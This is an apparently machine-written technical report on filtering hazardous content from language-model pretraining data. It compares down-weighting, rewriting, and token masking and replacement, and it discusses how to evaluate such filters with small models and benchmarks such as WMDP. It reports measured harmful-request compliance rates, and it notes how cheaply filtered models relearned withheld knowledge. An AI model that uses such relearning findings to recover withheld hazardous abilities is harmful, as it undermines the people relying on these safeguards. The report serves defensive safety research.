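Sampling hazardous documents less often reduces the number of times a model reads them, but doesn't bring it to zero. Suppose *n* documents state a dangerous fact, the classifier flags a share *r* of them, and the developer samples flagged documents at a weight *w*, where 0.1 means a tenth as often as usual. In one pass over the corpus, the model will read the fact on average

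*n* × (1 − *r* + *rw*)

times. The table shows the result for a fact that appears in 5,000 documents.

| Recall of the classifier | Exposures if flagged documents are removed | Exposures at a weight of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| 95% | 250 | 725 |
| 99% | 50 | 545 |
| 100% | 0 | 500 |

If the model needs about 300 exposures to learn the fact, removing flagged documents prevents learning when the classifier's recall is 95%, but giving them a weight of 0.1 doesn't prevent it at any recall. The better the classifier, the more protection the developer loses by giving flagged documents less weight instead of removing them. Repeated passes over the data add to the problem, because ten passes at a weight of 0.1 expose the model to a flagged document as often as one pass at full weight.

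The cost rule for thresholds also argues against intermediate weights. If a document has a probability *q* of being hazardous, keeping it at weight *w* has an expected cost of

*w* × *q* × *C*<sub>fn</sub> + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *q*) × *C*<sub>fp</sub>

This is linear in *w*, so the best choice is always to keep the document at full weight or remove it. At the threshold, every weight is equally good.

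An intermediate weight makes sense only if the harm isn't proportional to the number of exposures. Suppose a harmless fact appears 20,000 times in the flagged documents and a dangerous one appears 1,000 times. At a weight of 0.1, the model in effect trains on the harmless fact 2,000 times and the dangerous one 100 times, and may learn only the harmless one. But reducing the weight works only if the dangerous facts are much rarer than the harmless ones, and a larger model might still learn a fact from 100 exposures.

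### Turning harmful pages into lessons

Maini and colleagues tried to keep the information in harmful pages while changing how those pages present it. On their scale, 0 means safe, and the five levels above it run from mild profanity to hate speech, threats and instructions for illegal acts. A page's score decided how the team treated it:

- Pages that scored 0 stayed unchanged.
- Llama-3.1-8B rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 as lessons, podcast scripts, conversations between a parent and child, and similar texts. The new versions explain why the subject is sensitive.
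- Pages that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant politely refuses. The team then turned these dialogues into short moral lessons.

They also tried tagging harmful text during training. They inserted a special marker at random positions in the text, on average one for every 20 tokens, so that the model would associate the marker with harmful content. When the model writes an answer, a program can compare several possible continuations and discard the half most likely to be followed by the marker.

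The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and then taught them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Afterwards, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. But further training on harmless material can weaken refusals, so the team trained the models on school mathematics problems and tested them again. From the third row of the table on, each row adds one measure to the row above it.

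| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded | Average of nine general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| With rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| With refusal dialogues | 25.1% | – |
| With moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| With tags | about 8% | – |

In Maini and colleagues' table, rewriting lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 10.2 points, the refusal dialogues by 8.5 and the moral lessons by 5.1, which doesn't support their claim that the moral lessons produced the largest gain. These differences also depend on the order in which the team added the measures. Tagging lowered the rate by about another 12 points, but it worked well only when it started in pretraining. When the team added tags only during the later instruction training, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded.

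Removing all the unsafe pages made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. The researchers think this happened because a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Their filter was much broader than a hazard filter, since a page could score 1 for mild swearing and 2 for financial advice without a disclaimer.

These success rates measure how often a model complies, not whether it has dangerous knowledge. The model that judged the answers looked for a clear and substantial example of the harmful behavior, but its instructions didn't require it to check whether the advice would work. A model without dangerous knowledge could comply with every request without being useful to an attacker.

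The benchmark results also give little support to the concern that removing unsafe pages loses important facts. The average score barely changed. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the unfiltered model scored 35.2%, the model trained only on safe pages scored 34.6%, and the model also trained on rewritten pages scored 33.0%.

### When a faithful rewrite keeps the hazard

Rewriting suits text that is harmful mainly because of its tone or point of view. In one of the team's examples, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent teaches a child about racism, explaining what happened and why it was wrong.

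In a dangerous procedure, the information itself is the hazard. The team's early prompts produced text that left out important details, so they revised the prompts, eventually telling the model to "retain as much knowledge as possible". A model that followed this instruction on a page about weapons would preserve the procedure and add a warning.

The instructions also required every sentence to be safe when read alone. This helps with slurs and slogans, which can be harmful in a single sentence, but much less with procedures, because each step may look harmless and become dangerous only in combination.

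Rewriting can give a model more chances to learn a hazard. In Nemotron-CC, a high-quality page could appear alongside five rewritten versions. A clear technical document that the hazard filter missed might also be rewritten several times, and experiments by Chang and colleagues suggest that paraphrases eventually teach a fact about as well as exact copies do. The hazard filter should therefore run before any rewriting. Running it again on the rewritten text would catch some of the documents it missed.

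A developer could instead tell the rewriting model to leave out the dangerous details. The model would have to recognize all of them, and someone would have to compare the two versions to check that none remained. Maini and colleagues checked their rewritten text by counting phrases associated with harm, such as "credit card fraud", and found far fewer than in the original. This shows that the wording changed, but a dangerous procedure could survive without containing any phrase on the list.

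Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Reading 84 billion tokens and writing 73 billion with an 8-billion-parameter model would take at least 1,700 H100 hours, by the same arithmetic as for FineWeb-Edu's teacher. That is about 3% of the 55,000 hours Gold and colleagues had for their whole project. If a hazard filter flagged 0.19% of FineWeb, as in the earlier example of filtering in stages, there would be only about 28 billion tokens to rewrite.

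### Does a model need to see harmful text?

The rise in compliance after removal fits an argument for leaving some toxic text in the corpus: a model with a clear concept of toxicity is easier to correct because later training can build on that concept. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) and Li and colleagues (2025, a different group from DCLM's) found that reducing harmful content in pretraining can make it harder to teach a model to refuse later. Models that had seen less toxic text were also worse at recognizing it.

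This argument is more convincing for toxic language than for dangerous knowledge. A model trained on polite text has still seen most of the words in an insult, so it can produce one without recognizing it. A technical procedure, however, depends on specific facts that the model may never have seen. The model only has to recognize the subject to refuse a question about the procedure, and it can learn that from news reports, history and safety advice.

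*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* withheld medical text from 1.8-billion-parameter models during pretraining, then trained them to refuse medical questions and answer other requests. A model trained with medical tokens hidden refused new medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other requests. The researchers suggest that the filtered model only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easier than recognizing toxic uses of familiar words.

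Removing whole documents gave a much worse result. The model trained this way refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical questions, so the concern about later correction may still apply to the filters developers have used for weapons text.

The filtered models were also worse than an unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease, though they could tell medical from non-medical text nearly as well. A developer who wants a model to refuse a few questions about pathogens but answer other microbiology questions would need it to make such fine distinctions.

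The experiment covers one subject and fairly small models, but it suggests that a developer can withhold technical details and still teach refusals. Non-technical discussion of the hazard and examples of refused requests are therefore probably worth keeping, but there is much less reason to keep working instructions.

### Removing single lines

A model can learn from even a short passage in a long document. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English web pages and found that it had learned some French, apparently from brief quotations. Dropping every page with such a quotation would have discarded a lot of English text to remove a few French sentences.

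One alternative is to filter individual lines instead of whole documents. *FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to label about 328,000 lines in 20,000 FineWeb documents. The model could invent its own labels for poor lines and produced 547, which the researchers reduced to eight categories, including navigation menus, advertising and offensive content. They counted the other 86% of lines as clean. Two people checked a sample, and their average agreement with the labels was 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

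A student model then scored every line in a 10-billion-token sample of FineWeb. Removing lines that it gave less than a 50% chance of being clean cut the data by 8%, and a threshold of 90% cut it by 25%. The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model five times on each version. Both filtered versions gave slightly higher HellaSwag scores than the original data and matched the original's best score with about a third less training. The evidence is limited because the models were tiny, they were tested on only one benchmark, and none was trained on text with random lines removed for comparison.

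The student would need changes before it could find hazards. GPT-4o mini saw up to 15 neighboring lines at once, but the student judges each line separately, so it couldn't recognize a procedure spread over several lines. Most of its errors were poor lines marked as clean. Henriksson and colleagues prefer this kind of error because it protects good text, but in a hazard filter it would be the more dangerous kind because it would leave hazardous text in the data.

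### Withholding single tokens

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* goes further and labels each token. The researchers made the labels with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable kind of content. The procedure had three steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Haiku described the features of Gemma 2 9B, another language model, and Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the medical ones. The team discarded features with unreliable descriptions and kept 600.
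2. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded to it unusually strongly, at least four standard deviations above their average.
3. A token next to a medical one also counted if at least one of the features responded to it at all. The team repeated this step until no more tokens qualified.

The third step lets the method label a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" instead of only the last word.

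Running the autoencoder over a full corpus would have taken too much compute, so the team trained a student model on its labels. The student combines two small language models, one that reads forward and one that reads backward. The words on both sides matter because "virus", for example, could refer to medicine or computer security. The student's F1 on web text was 0.08 higher than that of a classifier built on ModernBERT-Large, a bigger general-purpose model.

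The researchers then withheld medical tokens in two ways. Loss masking leaves the tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. Replacement swaps each token for a marker. Masking keeps the sentences intact, which helps the model learn from the remaining words. But because the model still uses the medical terms as context, it may learn something about what they mean.

To compare withholding tokens with removing documents, the team trained models with 521 million parameters on data filtered with varying strictness. It then measured each model's loss, or how badly it predicted text, aiming for a high loss on medical papers and a low loss on biology papers. For the same loss on medicine, withholding tokens gave a lower loss on biology than removing documents did, so it removed as much medical ability with less damage to a related subject.

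Comparing models by their loss on text somewhat favors masking, because masking directly prevents the model from learning to predict medical words. The team therefore also tested larger models, with 1.8 billion parameters, on medical exams. All the filtered models scored close to chance on two of these exams. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on some of the medical tests and about as well on other subjects.

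The researchers also measured how much medical text each of these larger models needed to match an unfiltered model. They compared the results with those for RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a trained model's internal representation of a subject.

| Method | Medical text needed to catch up (RMU = 1) |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Removing documents | 1.5 |
| Masking tokens | 3 |
| Replacing tokens | 13 |

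Replacing tokens gave about four times as much protection as masking them, which suggests that models learn from masked terms that remain in their input.

Medicine is a convenient stand-in for a hazardous subject because it is common on the web and Gemma had hundreds of features for it. A small model may have few useful features for a rare hazard. The researchers also tried a simpler method, in which Claude labeled whole sentences or documents and every token in them got the same label. Student models trained on these labels were only slightly worse. Even accurate labels identify only the tokens about the subject, and other tokens may also contribute to the dangerous ability.

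### Comparing the options

| Action | What the model can still learn | Harmless text lost | Added cost | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the document | What the filter missed | Everything else in the document | None | Read samples of removed and kept documents |
| Lower its weight | Potentially everything, with enough training | Little, though harmless facts also appear less often | None | Estimate how often each fact still appears |
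| Rewrite it | Whatever the new version keeps | Details that the rewriting model drops | Generating the new text | Compare the new version with the original |
| Mask tokens | What the filter missed, and something about the masked terms | Mainly wrongly flagged tokens | Scoring every token | Read the flagged passages in context |
| Replace tokens | What the filter missed or the surrounding text reveals | Wrongly flagged tokens and some context | Scoring every token | Read what remains around the gaps |

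Removal is the best choice for a document that is mostly about a dangerous technique, because it is easy to check and loses little worth keeping. Replacing tokens is more useful when a long textbook or review contains a few dangerous paragraphs. Rewriting is better for hateful or misleading text on a subject a model should know about. Giving documents less weight is best reserved for quality filtering.

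A developer could use the token classifier to choose between removal and replacement, for example by removing any document in which it flags more than a fifth of the tokens. The right threshold would depend on how much the remaining text reveals. If a filter hid only the names and quantities in a set of instructions, a reader could still see the order of the steps, and a model might learn it too.

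## Can small test models show that a hazard filter works?

Developers compare quality filters by training small proxy models on the text each filter selects. The same test is much less informative for a hazard filter. A small model usually can't answer questions about weapons even when trained on unfiltered text, so its failure to answer them after filtering is weak evidence that the filter worked. A larger model trained on the same filtered text might also learn what the small one didn't.

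Quality filters have a milder version of this problem. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports that some effects of FineWeb-Edu's filter reversed between models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters, although science accuracy improved at both sizes, by 2.1 and 2.5 points.

### Too little knowledge to remove

If a model knows a share *k* of the answers to a four-option test and guesses the rest, its expected score is

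*k* + 0.25 × (1 − *k*) = 0.25 + 0.75*k*

On a four-choice test, a model that can answer 2% of the questions and picks at random on the rest would score about 26.5%. A perfect filter would lower that by 1.5 points, to 25%, and a useless filter would leave it unchanged, so the two filters are hard to tell apart.

A test model can be too small to show whether a filter works, even on common subjects. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tried medical exams on models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters, but the unfiltered models were too weak for the exams to reveal the effect of filtering. The paper also chose to train on FineWeb-Edu because 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on ordinary FineWeb did poorly on the relevant tests.

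*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) shows how testing only small models can mislead. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on sequences of amino acids instead of words, with and without viral proteins. One test compared the models' predictions about mutations in viral proteins with laboratory measurements. Filtering significantly lowered the correlation only at 650 million parameters (by 0.068) and 3 billion (by 0.124), so someone who had stopped at 150 million might have concluded that the filter did nothing. A more sensitive test, of how well the models predicted hidden parts of viral proteins, detected a loss at every size.

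### How many questions does a comparison need?

In Anthropic's experiment, filtering lowered the WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%. Suppose another team wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, with a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. If the team treats the two models' answers as independent, the number of questions each model must answer is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

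where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two accuracies. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. The result is about 4,070 questions. For the model that knows 2% of the answers, detecting even a perfect filter would take about 13,300.

WMDP's biology and chemistry sections are much smaller, with 1,273 and 408 questions according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). The table applies the formula to both, and to the 868 biology questions that *Deep Ignorance* kept.

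| Questions | Number | Smallest fall with 80% power | Power to detect 2.9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 408 | 9.2 points | 14% |
| Biology, guessable questions removed | 868 | 6.3 points | 25% |
| Biology | 1,273 | 5.2 points | 35% |
| Biology and chemistry | 1,681 | 4.5 points | 44% |

The drops of 7.6 to 9 points in *Deep Ignorance* were large enough to detect on 868 questions. An effect the size of Anthropic's would probably not be statistically significant on the same set.

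A team can do better by comparing the models question by question. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, reveal no difference between them. If the models differ in correctness on a share *d* of the questions, the number needed is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [*d* − (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

| Share of questions on which only one model is right | Questions needed |
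|---|---|
| 44% (unrelated answers) | 4,070 |
| 30% | 2,790 |
| 20% | 1,860 |
| 10% | 920 |

Comparing the models question by question helps least when they mostly guess. Suppose the unfiltered model knows everything the filtered one does, and each guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer. At Anthropic's scores, exactly one model would be right on about 36% of the questions, so the team would still need about 3,350 questions. Real models may guess alike, for example by favoring long answers, which would reduce the number of questions needed.

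Adding more questions to a test doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Chen and colleagues give unexplained margins of 0.4 points for their scores. A test would need about 14,000 questions for the standard error from the choice of questions to be that small, so the margins probably measure something else, such as variation between repeated runs.

### Shortcuts in multiple-choice tests

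A score above chance doesn't prove that a model knows the subject. A model might choose the longest answer whenever it doesn't know the right one, and so guess correctly 46% of the time on WMDP's biology section. If filtering cuts the share of answers it knows from 12% to 8%, its score falls from 52.5% to 50.3%. The filter has removed a third of the model's knowledge, but the score has lost only 8% of its margin above the 25% expected from random guessing.

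The opposite mistake is also possible. A filter that removed many exam papers along with the hazardous text could make a model worse at spotting such patterns, which would lower the model's score even if it had lost no dangerous knowledge.

An experiment in *Deep Ignorance* suggests that test-taking tricks can raise multiple-choice scores. The team searched for a change to each model's internal activity that made it answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same change on other questions. The change was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, even for the filtered models, but not on the cloze version, which hides the list of options. The team suspects that it brought out general tricks for choosing among options.

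Removing flawed questions makes a test more trustworthy but less precise. The cloze version had to exclude questions such as those with "all of the above" among the answers, leaving 1,076. A team could keep more questions by rewriting the wrong answers to match the correct one in length and detail.

Open questions have no options to choose from, so guessing earns a score close to zero. Anthropic's scores imply that the two models know 11.6% and 7.7% of the answers, if they guess at random on the rest. Detecting that difference would take about 910 open questions, instead of 4,070 multiple-choice ones. This assumes that someone can grade the answers accurately, and that the models can write every answer they could have recognized among the options.

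In the token-level study, Claude Sonnet 4 graded answers to common health questions for relevance, coherence and correctness. Models trained with medical tokens withheld gave correct answers 10 times less often than the unfiltered model according to the paper's text, and up to 20 times less often according to a figure caption. Some answers used medical words in false statements, such as that bone cysts are a kind of bacteria, so a test that only looked for medical vocabulary would have missed the difference.

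### Measuring loss and relearning

As with quality filters, small models give a clearer signal if researchers measure probabilities instead of counting correct answers. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical documents from FineWeb-Edu, amounting to 20% of its tokens. They measured each model's loss on the correct answers to medical and other questions. The table shows how much filtering raised that loss, so a higher number means a larger decline in performance.

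| Parameters | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 1.03 billion | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 |

Even the smallest model shows a large effect on medicine and a smaller one on biology, though it might score near chance on the same questions. A developer could use such a test to reject a filter that does nothing, or one that harms the model's performance in a neighboring field too much.

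Researchers can also measure loss on held-out text from the subject, which gives a result for every token instead of one per question. However, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) notes that lower loss on technical papers might partly reflect familiarity with their citations, section headings and formatting codes, and it controls for this. The token-level study went further and used a language model to remove unrelated documents from its test sets, then excluded unrelated tokens from the remaining documents.

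A third approach is to train the filtered model on the missing subject and see how quickly it catches up with an unfiltered one. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models needed only 100,000 to 130,000 tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered models' loss on similar papers. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtered models still scored below unfiltered ones on questions after 300 million tokens. The studies differ in many ways, but the results may differ because a model needs little text to learn how papers in a field are written and much more to learn the facts. A developer should therefore measure the model's accuracy on questions as well as its loss during this training.

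Tests on small models can also underestimate a safeguard. Besides filtering, Glarou and Jaggi tried interrupting pretraining at intervals to train the model to predict medical text badly. At 113 million parameters, this tripled the amount of medical text the model needed to catch up. At 1.03 billion parameters, with a gentler setting, it multiplied the amount by 20.

### What does a 7,000-fold slowdown mean?

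The token-level study expresses a filter's effect as a compute slowdown. The researchers take a filtered model's loss on medical text and estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. If the filtered model used 100 units of compute and an unfiltered one would need 5, the slowdown is 20.

The slowdown grew with model size across models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At 1.8 billion, it reached a factor of about 30 with document removal and over 7,000 with token replacement.

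A simplified formula shows why the numbers get so large. Suppose the loss of unfiltered models falls with compute *C* as *aC*<sup>−*α*</sup>, and the loss of filtered models as *bC*<sup>−*β*</sup>. Setting the two losses equal gives

slowdown = (*b* / *a*)<sup>1/*α*</sup> × *C*<sup>1 − *β*/*α*</sup>

Filtered models improve more slowly on medical text, so *β* is smaller than *α* and the slowdown grows with compute. Loss also changes slowly with compute, so a modest difference in loss corresponds to a huge difference in compute. If *α* is 0.05, a 19% higher loss corresponds to a slowdown of about 30 times, and a 56% higher loss to about 7,000 times.

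With about 20 training tokens per parameter, the usual ratio for efficient training, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so a slowdown of 30 means that the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to about 21 million parameters. The smallest model in the study had 61 million, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extending the unfiltered curve below any model the researchers trained. Token filtering clearly had a very large effect, but its exact size is uncertain.

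Filtered models can keep improving even as the slowdown grows. If *α* is 0.05 and *β* is 0.04, a 1,000-fold increase in compute increases the slowdown only about 4-fold, so the filtered model improves as much as an unfiltered one would with about 250 times the compute. Similarly, from the smallest protein model to the largest, the correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it, so the gap widened even though both kinds of model improved. If the danger begins at some fixed level of ability, a developer needs to know how capable the filtered model is, as well as how far it lags behind an unfiltered one.

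### What can medicine show about a rarer subject?

Medicine is common enough on the web that models learn a measurable amount of it, and biology is closely enough related that filtering out medical text could also reduce what models learn about biology. Experiments on medicine can therefore show whether withholding text prevents learning, and which way of withholding it does the least harm to related subjects.

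Small test models can't show that a developer will find text about a rare hazard as reliably as the test's classifier found text about its own subject. The token-level study tested this indirectly by flipping some of its classifier's labels at random. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, and a classifier for a rare subject would probably make more errors to begin with.

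The rarity of hazardous text also limits what a small model can learn from it. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter needs 36 billion tokens. If 0.01% of the corpus is hazardous, that includes 3.6 million hazardous tokens without any filter. A large model's 15 trillion training tokens would include 1.5 billion hazardous ones, and a filter that caught 95% of them would still leave 75 million, about 20 times as many as in the small model's unfiltered data. A small model's lack of knowledge about the hazard is therefore weak evidence that the filter would work at full size.

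A developer could add hazardous text to the small model's corpus until as much remained after filtering as in the large model's corpus. In the example, that would be 75 million tokens, or 0.2% of the small filtered corpus, which is 400 times the share in the large one. The test would be stricter in one way, but the experiments with invented biographies suggest that learning depends on a subject's share of the corpus and the model's size as well as the amount of text.

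*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* uses a rarer target than medicine. Four subjects with both harmless and dangerous uses each make up 0.25% of its training text, or 1% in total. It studies a method that keeps knowledge of each subject in a separate part of the model, which a developer can switch off. The researchers labeled the subjects by dataset, so their experiment tests what happens once someone has identified the text. It doesn't test whether a classifier could find that text on the web.

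### Does filtering get better or worse with size?

Researchers at EleutherAI and Geodesic Research have said they want to establish scaling laws for hazard filtering but lacked the compute. A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a result changes with model size or training compute. A developer could use one to estimate how much of a hazard filter's effect in a small model would remain in a large one.

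Experiments published in 2026 mostly show the relative effect growing with model size. It grew in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters in the token-level study and up to 3 billion in the study by Maiwald and colleagues. According to Maiwald and colleagues, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* reports the same trend in language models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Glarou and Jaggi's results are less clear, because the effect of plain filtering on medical questions stayed about the same from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. The trend also depends partly on the measure. Larger models need more compute for each further improvement, so a constant gap in loss can still mean a growing slowdown.

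The studies also had different results on relearning. As a proportion of their pretraining, larger models needed less further training to catch up in the token-level study but more in the protein study. This may be partly because Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining, whereas larger models got more in the token-level study. Undoing the protein filter cost under $80 in computing time even for the largest model. The team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so small differences between sizes may be chance.

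These trends may not continue, because a capable enough model might learn from the few documents a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists two related unsolved questions: whether larger models that learn from fewer examples need more extensive filtering, and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from text that a filter correctly judged harmless.

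They also cite OpenAI's finding that filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, whose larger version has about 120 billion parameters. The details of the filter could explain this result as well as the model's scale could.

O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, also finds it hard to reconcile OpenAI's result with the positive ones from Anthropic and *Deep Ignorance*, which he led. He calls for more transparent experiments, including work on scaling laws. A commenter replying to him argues that a model so easily kept ignorant can't be very smart, because one that understood chemistry and biology well should be able to work out what was missing. That argument is plausible for principles that follow from general science, but weaker for facts discovered only by experiment, which a model can't deduce however well it reasons.

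Settling the question would require training pairs of filtered and unfiltered models at several sizes, with the same rare target and the same filter. Training one pair at the size used in *Deep Ignorance* takes about 31,000 H100 hours, and a pair with ten times the parameters and ten times the training text would take about 3 million.
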